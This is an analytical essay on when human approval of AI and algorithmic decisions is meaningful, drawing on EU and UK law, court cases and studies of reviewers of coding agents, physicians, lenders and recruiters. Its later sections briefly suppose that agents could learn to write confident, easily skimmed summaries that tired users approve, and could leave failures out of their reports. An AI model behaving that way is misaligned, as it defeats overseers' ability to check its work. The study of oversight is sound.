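The score is the share of wrong recommendations a clerk refuses minus the share of right ones she refuses. A clerk who approves everything scores 0 − 0 = 0. A clerk who refuses one recommendation in ten at random also scores 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, although her refusals might convince an inspector that she is checking them. A clerk who refuses eight in ten of the wrong recommendations and one in fifty of the right ones scores 0.8 − 0.02 = 0.78. The closer the score is to zero, the more nominal the oversight. The measure is crude because it gives a small overpayment the same weight as a mistake that costs a family its rent money.

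A long record without refusals is hard to interpret because a careful supervisor and a careless one will leave identical records if the system has made no serious mistakes. Baum and Laux point out that the careful supervisor still contributes something, because she would have stopped a bad output. An employer could tell the two apart by slipping in a few recommendations known to be wrong.

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system and able to intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. They argue that a person oversees only when acting as a switch, though the same person may also be a gate. That seems too strict. A clerk who studies each file and refuses the bad recommendations is overseeing the system in any ordinary sense, even though she is a gate and nothing happens without her approval.

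Their practical worry about approval gates is sounder. A person whose signature keeps the work moving is part of the production process, and she may lose the distance she needs to criticise it. They suggest that an independent reviewer should examine patterns across many decisions, and that the software should flag where the approver's judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

### What real oversight needs

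Philosophers have studied the same problem in autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, under the name "meaningful human control". Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in 2018. The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires its results to be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it.

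Tracking requires that a person approving an AI system's recommendations can learn of a good reason to refuse, recognise it, and change the result by refusing. Tracing requires that she can fairly be held responsible for the decision. In practice, she needs power, independent information, time, competence and the freedom to refuse.

A reviewer's approval is a placebo control if she cannot change the result. For example, payment may stop as soon as the software flags a claim, a week before she sees the file. Or her "reject" button may only send the case back to the same software, which returns the same answer.

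A reviewer who sees only a system's output can check it only against itself. Software that has confused two people with the same name will produce a consistent summary of the wrong person. A reviewer can also lose her independence gradually. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has come to depend on an early-warning system's predictions, so that she draws on them even when she overrides it. Explanations of the system's output may not solve this. They don't necessarily help people notice that a system is unsuited to a case, and they may make people rely on it too much, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a law firm's summary of work by the EU's data protection supervisor.

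A person asked for approval needs enough time to read the information available to her. A programmer whose AI agent asks her to approve 2,000 changed lines of code every few minutes can open any of the files, but she doesn't have time to read them all.

A reviewer may have the whole file and enough time to read it, and still be unable to tell a sound recommendation from a bad one. Automation tends to make this worse. In her classic paper "Ironies of Automation", cited by Baum and Laux, Lisanne Bainbridge observed that machines often leave people with more demanding work while depriving them of the practice they need to do it.

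Finally, a reviewer may be allowed to refuse but be penalised for it. McClune (2026) argues in an opinion piece, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, that the systems penalise the person who overrides them. A case in the EU supervisor's report gives this some support. Advisers had the authority to override a system's classifications, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from their organisation often kept them from intervening effectively.

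A person who has everything on this list may still stop paying attention after hundreds of routine requests, so the conditions make real oversight possible but do not guarantee it.

### Decisions taken "solely" by machine

The oldest European test is whether a machine decided alone. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces it to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. Its modern form is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan or a benefit. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where they are allowed, the safeguards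 include rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision, according to the law firm Covington (2025).

The EU's data protection authorities said in guidelines first adopted in 2017 that oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and that a company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". Otherwise, a company could escape the rule by paying someone to click a button. The Dutch authority quotes both phrases in its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), and notes that nobody has yet fully defined what makes intervention meaningful.

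The guidelines call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. A clerk who signs everything unread would fail this requirement, but a clerk who has full authority on paper and is reprimanded by her manager for using it could easily meet it.

Once a review passes the test, Article 22 stops applying altogether. In three rulings in April 2023 on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that people's right to information about an algorithm's logic also covers only fully automated decisions. Under this reading, someone whose case gets a hurried review that barely passes has fewer rights than someone whose case gets no review at all. Metikoš (2023) criticises the court's limit in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally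 takes. Austria's data protection authority had read the right to information more broadly in 2020.

### Uber's reviewers and SCHUFA's scores

In one of the Amsterdam cases, the court had to decide whether human review had really taken place. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It told the court that software detected possible fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision, under protocols that required them to analyse other facts as well. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court found three of the deactivations were fully automated. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, states that Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver had a personal interview before he lost his account, which made human intervention plausible enough for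 the court.

The court expected Uber to show how its reviewers had influenced the decisions. This requirement exposes reviews that exist only in a company's protocols. Interviewing the driver is imperfect evidence of a real review, because a company could interview every driver and still follow the software, and a good reviewer might clear a driver from the documents alone. The three rulings reached well beyond deactivation. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists ride allocation, pricing, driver ratings and fraud scores among the processes the court treated as automated decisions.

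A later case against Uber was simpler because the regulator found no reviewers to assess. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined the company €824,990,000 over deactivations between 2018 and 2022, citing the "complete absence of human intervention", according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber disagrees and says its policies include human reviews, Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026) reports. Its appeal is pending, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

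Sometimes one organisation runs the algorithm and another employs the person who nominally decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores, and banks use them to decide on loans. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, as Rijo explains. If a bank's staff nearly always follow the score, the agency can no longer point to them as proof that a person decided. But the phrase sets no threshold, and an employee might check every application properly and still agree with an accurate score 99 times in 100.

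### The UK's criteria

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act made most such decisions lawful from 5 February 2026, provided the organisation applies safeguards. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". If a reviewer's role was only nominal, that alone often won't make the decision unlawful, but the organisation will have owed the person those safeguards, including an explanation and a way to contest the result.

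The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, spelled out "meaningful" in draft guidance in March 2026. Under ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

- assess the decision early enough to affect it;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks; and
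- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

A reviewer should check every decision, because occasional spot checks leave the unchecked decisions without meaningful human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement either. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming, so the final version had apparently not yet been published.

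These criteria are more precise than the EU guidelines. However, they cover when a review takes place but not how long the reviewer has, and they don't mention penalties for refusing. They are also lenient about what information the reviewer needs. In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager issues a warning after reviewing the system's data. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, but if the clock was wrong, the manager would probably find out only by asking the employee.

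### "Effectively overseen"

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use, regardless of whether a machine decided alone. They must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

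Baum and Laux consider this a stronger protection than the wording of Article 22, which a perfunctory gate could satisfy. They read Article 14 as requiring a switch that somebody is ready and able to use. The difference is smaller in practice, since the 2017 guidelines already rule out the perfunctory gate. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* is more critical, and argues that both laws neglect the quality of oversight and that someone should continually assess whether it works. "Effectively" sets a demanding standard, but nobody has quantified it, and Baum and Laux consider it unresolved how much risk an overseer has to remove.

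The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines oversight as effective if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". A diligent, well-trained reviewer who makes decisions worse would fail this standard, though she could meet all the ICO's criteria. Applying it would mean measuring errors with and without her review. The definition is part of a discussion of the subject and imposes no legal duty.

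Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026. An amendment postponed this to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### The benefits officer

Suppose that software recommends whether to grant or refuse housing benefit, and that 5 percent of its recommendations are wrong. A recommendation never takes effect until an officer signs it. She works 450 minutes a day and needs 10 minutes to read a file properly. At first her approval is real. She has 30 cases a day, all the applicants' documents and complete freedom to refuse, and she refuses 80 percent of the wrong recommendations and, by mistake, 2 percent of the right ones.

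Her office then raises the load to 300 cases, which leaves 90 seconds for each. She can properly read at most 45 files, or 15 percent, and signs the other 255 unread. If she can't tell in advance which files need reading, she now refuses only 12 percent of the wrong recommendations.

Alternatively, the load stays at 30, but her screen shows only the software's summary. One applicant earns €200 a month, which the software has recorded as €200 a week. The summary gives his monthly income as about €867 and recommends refusal. She could not find the mistake from the summary, however long she studied it. Suppose that only one wrong recommendation in ten is detectable from the screen.

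Or she keeps the time and the documents, but each refusal counts against her in her annual review. She becomes a quarter as willing to refuse as before. The table shows the effect of each change, and of all of them together:

| Working conditions | Wrong recommendations refused | Right recommendations refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cases, full files, free to refuse | 80% | 2% | 78 points |
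| 300 cases | 12% | 0.3% | 11.7 points |
| Summary only | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| Penalty for refusing | 20% | 0.5% | 19.5 points |
| All three restrictions | 2.5% | 0.5% | 2 points |

In the last row, 90 seconds is long enough to read the summary, so the heavy load does no further harm. Her approval is now nominal, yet she refuses nearly two recommendations a day. About four in five of those refusals are mistakes, because correct recommendations are far more common than wrong ones. An inspector who only counted her refusals, about 400 a year, might conclude that the oversight was working.

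The legal tests would catch some of these changes more easily than others. With 300 cases, she is in effect spot-checking, so the 255 decisions she signs without reading are solely automated under the ICO's draft. The summary-only screen fails the EU guidelines because she can't consider all the relevant data, but the office could argue that she meets the ICO's criteria by weighing the factors shown. The penalty is the hardest to detect because the office's records would show a trained officer with time, documents and formal authority. An investigator would have to ask what happens to officers who refuse.

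Under any of these conditions, the office could truthfully announce that a human approves every decision. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses its title word, modelled on "greenwashing", for language that puts a system in the best possible light without disclosing its uncomfortable facts. Such language can hide nominal oversight, and the law can reward it. An EU proposal on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim that one did. Wilson and colleagues also blame the word "loop". Someone kept in the loop by friends only receives news, whereas an engineer's control loop includes the power to act on it. They advise anyone who hears "human in the loop" to ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it.

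The office with 300 cases a day could be more candid by letting recommendations take effect after a day unless the officer stopped them. She would spend her time on the 45 files she can read, and the other 255 applicants would lose no protection, since she was already signing their decisions unread. But the office would then be openly making 255 automated decisions a day. In the EU, it would need a legal basis for them under Article 22 and would owe those applicants the accompanying safeguards. If it keeps the signatures, it can avoid these duties until somebody checks how many files she reads.

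## How much human approval catches in practice

People who approve an AI system's actions one at a time often catch only a few of its mistakes. In one test, about a thousand people working with a coding agent stopped roughly one dangerous command in seven. In another, most physicians failed to report that a diagnostic AI had got worse, even when researchers asked them directly. Loan officers and recruiters have improved on an AI's recommendations, though not always. The loan officers typically spent half an hour talking to each applicant.

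### Permission prompts

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can show a permission prompt that asks the user to approve or reject a command or other action before the agent takes it. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that an automated check would replace most of these prompts by default, and gave figures on how users had been answering them.

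Users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve the prompts by reflex.

The 97 percent approval rate for commands proves nothing by itself, because most commands are safe and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Plans also give people more to disagree with than commands do. A user may reject a plan because it isn't what she wanted, but she is unlikely to have a preference about a command that lists the files in a folder.

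To test human approval against a known right answer, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused, while the automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

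That drop may reflect approval fatigue, the obvious explanation, in which people pay less attention after many routine requests. It may also have occurred because the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and people protecting their own files might look harder. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which should have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was also justifying a product change, so it had a reason to choose tests on which the prompts would do badly.

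Among sessions of real work that the company's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. People evidently approve harmful actions in their own projects, but flagged sessions aren't typical, so the figure doesn't measure how often this happens.

Many users no longer see all the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. The 97 percent figure covers only the requests that people still receive.

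### What one approval is worth

The two rates give a rough measure of how much safer a command is once somebody has approved it:

odds of danger after approval = odds before × P(approves | dangerous) / P(approves | safe)

The testers approved 86.4 percent of dangerous commands. Since nearly all commands are safe, the approval rate for safe ones must be close to the overall rate of 97 percent. The ratio of the two rates is 0.864 / 0.97 = 0.89, so an approval lowers the odds that a command is dangerous by only about 11 percent.

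Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous. People approve 9,700 of them, including between eight and nine of the dangerous ones. The dangerous share falls from 1 in 1,000 proposed commands to about 1 in 1,120 approved ones. A refusal is stronger evidence than an approval. It multiplies the odds of danger by about 4.5 (0.136 / 0.03), though nearly all the refused commands are safe.

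These approvals are weak, but they do have some effect. Refusing a command stops it, and people seem to refuse dangerous commands more often than ordinary ones. The difference is about 10.6 percentage points, close to the 11.7 points for the imaginary benefits officer with 300 cases a day.

However, the 97 percent comes from users doing their own work, while the 13.6 percent comes from paid testers. Anthropic doesn't say how often the testers refused ordinary commands. If they refused 1 percent of them, an approval would lower the odds that a command was dangerous by about 13 percent. If they refused 10 percent, it would lower the odds by only 4 percent, and if they refused ordinary commands as often as dangerous ones, it wouldn't change the odds at all.

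### What developers say they check

Many developers who carefully review a coding agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67 percent among the other developers, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

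Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. Heavy use could explain the gap, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and get more tired of prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could injure someone, also reported less care than others for six of the seven types of action.

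People reported their own habits, and the sample wasn't representative. The researchers also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people finished the survey implausibly fast.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show which lines of a file have changed, less often approved four kinds of risky action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

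Permission prompts often fail to catch an agent's harmful actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files.

People seem to pay more attention to whether the agent is doing what they asked than to whether its commands are risky. In the survey, 65 percent said they had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, while 34 percent had done so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. This fits the high rejection rate for plans.

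Users who turn off approval prompts can still supervise the agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users give the agent more freedom. But Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users had gone from being gates, who approve each action, to being switches, who can stop the agent as it works.

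A long run of approvals can also mislead the people who design these tools. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. A tool that learned from past approvals could then wrongly classify a tired user as satisfied.

### Prompts in plain language

People did much better in a short session with clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who didn't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Each prompt described the action in ordinary words, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved.

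The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 94.1 percent of the necessary ones and 40.3 percent of the others. The same calculation gives 0.403 / 0.941 = 0.43, so an approval lowered the odds that an action went beyond the task by 57 percent. The table compares this with Anthropic's figures, using the 97 percent from ordinary users throughout:

| Test | Unwanted actions approved | Other actions approved | Fall in the odds after approval |
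|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all testers | 86.4% | 97% | 11% |
| Anthropic, early in a session | about 83% | 97% | 14% |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | about 95% | 97% | 2% |
| Yan, every action reviewed | 40.3% | 94.1% | 57% |

The wording may explain only part of the difference. People in Yan's experiment answered just 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions went beyond the task, so participants had frequent reminders to stay alert. An action can also go beyond the task without being dangerous. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only seven let it post publicly that they were away.

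Another 35 people first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they could choose to let the assistant go ahead, make it ask first or forbid the action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 67 percent of the actions that went beyond the task. Their overall block rate for these actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who reviewed everything.

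Yet the people with rules didn't feel reliably less in control. Writing rules may have reassured them, but the experiment can't establish this, and Yan assigned some later recruits to the rules group without randomising. Either way, their feeling of control was a poor guide to how much they were stopping.

### Physicians and a failing AI

A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, summarised in *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), tested whether experts notice when an AI gets worse. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90 percent to 60, then 50, and finally 0. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 percent to about 58 percent. Only six of them (12.5 percent) volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 37.5 percent said so when asked directly.

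The physicians were still using their own judgment. If the AI was always wrong in the last stage, every correct answer there came from a physician who overruled it, so they overruled it in more than half of cases. At the start, the AI was right 90 percent of the time and the physicians were right 81 percent, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time.

Their review therefore lowered accuracy by about 9 points while the AI worked well and raised it by about 58 once the AI had failed completely. If those were the only two possibilities and all errors were equally serious, review would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was broken more than about 13 percent of the time. A hospital could do much better if somebody noticed the failure and switched the AI off.

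One group had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing that is meant to stop people from relying on the AI. It didn't improve performance, and in the last stage that group got 52 percent right, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The gap may be partly chance because there were so few physicians. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues in that stage, which could have made an independent first judgement harder.

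Neely notes that this was a laboratory task involving a single skill, and that 38 percent of the participants were still in training. The AI also failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice, which makes the low detection rate more worrying, because a gradual decline should be harder to notice.

### Lending and hiring

Human review has worked better in some lending decisions. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports on an experiment that encouraged loan officers to question an AI's recommendations. It found that the officers and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. Lu told ASU News that the gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which the algorithm was wrong and a person corrected it. Too much disagreement made the decisions worse.

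The researchers showed some evaluators the factors behind each of the algorithm's recommendations. These evaluators didn't disagree with the algorithm much more often than the others did, but they chose better cases to disagree about, especially when its reasons seemed to contradict one another. They wrongly rejected fewer qualified borrowers without approving significantly more risky ones.

Judges also often disagree with algorithms. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on judges who receive algorithmic risk scores, reports that judges in one study followed the recommendations 70 percent of the time, far less often than coders approve an agent's commands. But in other research, only some of the judges outperformed the algorithm.

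Chen and colleagues estimated how the officers' changes affected profit at a Chinese lender to small businesses. Across 18,490 loans, the average profit was 13,153 yuan, about 9 percent more than the estimated 12,109 yuan if the company had followed its AI. Even so, the officers' changes made about 43 percent of the loans less profitable.

The estimate is uncertain because it assumes that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on the AI's terms. The officers lent more on average, at lower interest and for longer, and any of these differences could affect the risk. The officers worked under very different conditions from someone answering permission prompts. They typically interviewed each applicant for about 30 minutes and had to record the reasons for their decision. They approved an average of 792 loans each that year, or about three per working day. Their contribution shrank at the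 busiest hours and around public holidays, which Chen and colleagues attribute to mental fatigue.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examined recruiters at Denmark's largest job portal, who see CVs without names, photos or gender. Kaya and Bogers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so 1 means equal chances. For jobs where recruiters looked at the AI's suggestions, the ratio was 0.71 for the AI's top candidates and 0.79 for those the recruiters contacted from its list. It rose to 0.85 once the recruiters had added candidates from their own searches. When recruiters ignored the AI's list, the ratio was 0.81.

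Results were more equal when recruiters looked at candidates more closely. Among candidates on the AI's list, the ratio was 0.65 for those the recruiters only saw, 0.74 for those whose details they opened and 0.79 for those they contacted. But the recruiters chose when to use the list, so the jobs they used it for may have differed from the others. Kaya works for the portal. Equal chances also don't show that the recruiters picked the most suitable people.

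An earlier experiment found no such correction. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Some received advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others from one that favoured men and Germans. Participants knew which kind of AI they had, but they were just as likely to follow the discriminatory one as the other. Professionals slightly favoured women when they had no AI advice, but favoured men when the discriminatory AI advised them.

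Participants picked even a strongly recommended applicant only about 55 percent of the time, so they weren't approving the AI's advice by reflex. They often disagreed with it, but their disagreements didn't remove the bias. In follow-up interviews, participants said they got no feedback on whether their decisions were right and wanted more guidance on when to overrule an AI.

### Useful review and reflexive approval

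Training and awareness of the risks weren't enough for good review. The physicians had medical training, many of the developers knew about security incidents, and the hiring and banking professionals knew when their AI was likely to discriminate. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer didn't help either in the one trial that tested this, which used heart sounds.

Reviewers seem to catch much less when they have many decisions to make. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, and loan officers added less value when they were busy. Both results suggest that workload was the cause, though neither proves it. A loan officer who approves three loans a day can investigate each one, whereas Anthropic estimates that permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

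Useful reviewers also had something to check the AI against. Loan officers could ask an applicant about a lawsuit or a gap in her cash flow, and people supervising Yan's assistant could compare each action with the task. According to the field experiment on loans, reviewers also need some sign of which recommendations to doubt, such as reasons that contradict one another. Without one, they may overrule good recommendations as readily as bad ones.

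Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their customers use. That is sensible if such requests are rare and clear, but people will probably approve a request as quickly as the 50 routine ones before it if it looks the same. A coding agent could keep its requests rare and clear by asking for fewer approvals and describing what each action would change.

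## Whether nominal control weakens real oversight of AI

An approval step that catches few mistakes may still be better than nothing, but it can also leave people less safe than having no step at all, by replacing a better safeguard, drawing blame away from the people who could fix the system, or weakening the reviewer's judgement. A step that once worked can also become nominal as the AI gets faster and more capable, even if the rules stay the same. There is some evidence for each of these claims, but nobody seems to have measured how often the harm outweighs the benefit of the mistakes that weak approval catches.

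### Taking the place of better safeguards

Officials often answer worries about a flawed algorithm by promising that a person will make the final decision. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts that give people this role. According to Green, most research finds that people are bad at judging when to overrule an algorithm. If so, the promise of human review reassures the public without making the tool safer, and an agency can adopt an algorithm it should have improved or abandoned.

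One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about the software's errors and biases, but let judges consult it when sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning contradictory, because a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, it raises those same worries that the judge's discretion was supposed to settle.

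*Loomis* is good evidence that a human role can tip a decision in favour of a doubtful tool. But the court also ordered that a list of concerns about COMPAS accompany the scores, so the case doesn't show that the human role displaced other safeguards. Several of the policies Green examined also require both human oversight and testing of algorithms for accuracy and fairness by agencies or vendors. Human review sometimes works, too. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

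Green also argues that when a tool is inherently unjust, even excellent review would do harm by making it harder to argue against using the tool at all. That may be true, but the objection applies to real control as much as to nominal control, so it doesn't show that a weak approval step is worse than none.

### Absorbing the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the idea to people who absorb the blame for accidents they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology at their expense.

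In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error, although the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started it.

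Something similar happened after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Two months later, investigators reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking had been off while Uber's software was driving. The driver may have been looking at her phone, so some of the blame on her may have been fair.

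Detroit police arrested an innocent man after facial recognition software misidentified him. Green reports that both the companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the police investigation, and that the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the software was wrong 96 percent of the time. A company or department that can blame a mistake on the person who approved the result has less reason to fix the system.

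Experiments suggest that people readily blame the human when a person and an AI share responsibility. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), participants shifted responsibility for a joint error from the AI to its human teammate, even when they were the teammate. Earlier research cited in the paper found that people blame an AI more than a person for the same error, but the newer result is more relevant to approval, where a person and a machine produce the decision together.

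The approver doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits targeted its manufacturer. Elish suggests two reasons: the press learned of the accidents only after long inquiries, and the technicians couldn't have known that the machine had malfunctioned. Even at Three Mile Island, the official investigation recommended better control-room design. Elish's cases also concern public blame rather than legal liability, and the law can penalize the company, as the Dutch fine against Uber shows. Nominal approval probably does the most damage soon after an accident, when it is easy to see who approved the decision but few people understand the system's design.

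### Habit and lost skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." A programmer who supervises a coding agent writes less code herself, so she gets less practice at spotting errors in code. Routine approval also encourages shortcuts. Some experienced developers, for example, assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

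Careless approvals could also distort the agent's training. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success when it trains the next version, a tired user's approval counts as much as a careful user's. The agent might then learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that people approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential feedback loop but don't report having observed it.

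Some evidence suggests, though not conclusively, that routine approval itself wears people down. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, though perhaps not because of fatigue. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that their corrections made any difference. They had reason to, since their feedback was used to update the assistant only once. Such doubts probably make reviewers less careful, but a study of eight people is too small to show whether they do.

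Lost skill is a reason to be careful about automation, but not a reason to think that weak approval is worse than none. A programmer who hands her work to an agent loses practice whether or not she has to click "approve". Some people also seem to get better at supervising, since experienced users of coding agents interrupt them more often than new users do.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to approve steps in a plan she can hardly follow. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adjust. Both points make it likely that people will adapt slowly, but neither shows that they can't adapt.

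### When the system outgrows the reviewer

Approval can become nominal even when reviewers remain skilled and careful. Suppose an engineer can properly review 500 lines of code a day, and her company's agent writes 500. A year later it writes 5,000. She reads as carefully as before, so she now covers only a tenth of the code, but she still approves every change, as company policy requires.

Some companies already have a great deal of AI-written code to review. Anthropic said its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). The engineers may have reviewed this code well, but they had to understand it without having written it.

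More time wouldn't help a reviewer who can't judge the work. Green points out that agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than people do, and then ask people to correct the predictions. An agent's account of its work may not help either, because it can leave out failures or give reasons that didn't drive its actions.

But more capable AI can also help with checking. Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. People can also move to work they can still do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between correcting single outputs as they appear and "systemic" oversight, in which someone looks for patterns across many cases and has the system retrained or redesigned. A hospital could have one specialist correct individual scan reports and another watch for a decline in accuracy over thousands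 of them.

But an organisation will make this change only if it notices that the old approval has stopped working. It can't learn that from its policies or signatures, so it has to measure what reviewers catch. The growth of AI capability is therefore the most worrying of the four mechanisms, because it can make a well-designed control nominal without anybody making a mistake.

### Reasons to keep a weak control

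Once people have a formal right to refuse, regulators and courts can strengthen it. European law restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, and regulators and courts built on that rule to demand meaningful human involvement. If the law had given people no role, that demand would have required new legislation.

Approvals and refusals also leave a record. Because the software asked users for approval, Anthropic could compare how often they approved commands with how often they approved plans. One drawback is that a signature showing who approved a decision also shows whom to blame, but without the record an investigator may not be able to work out what happened.

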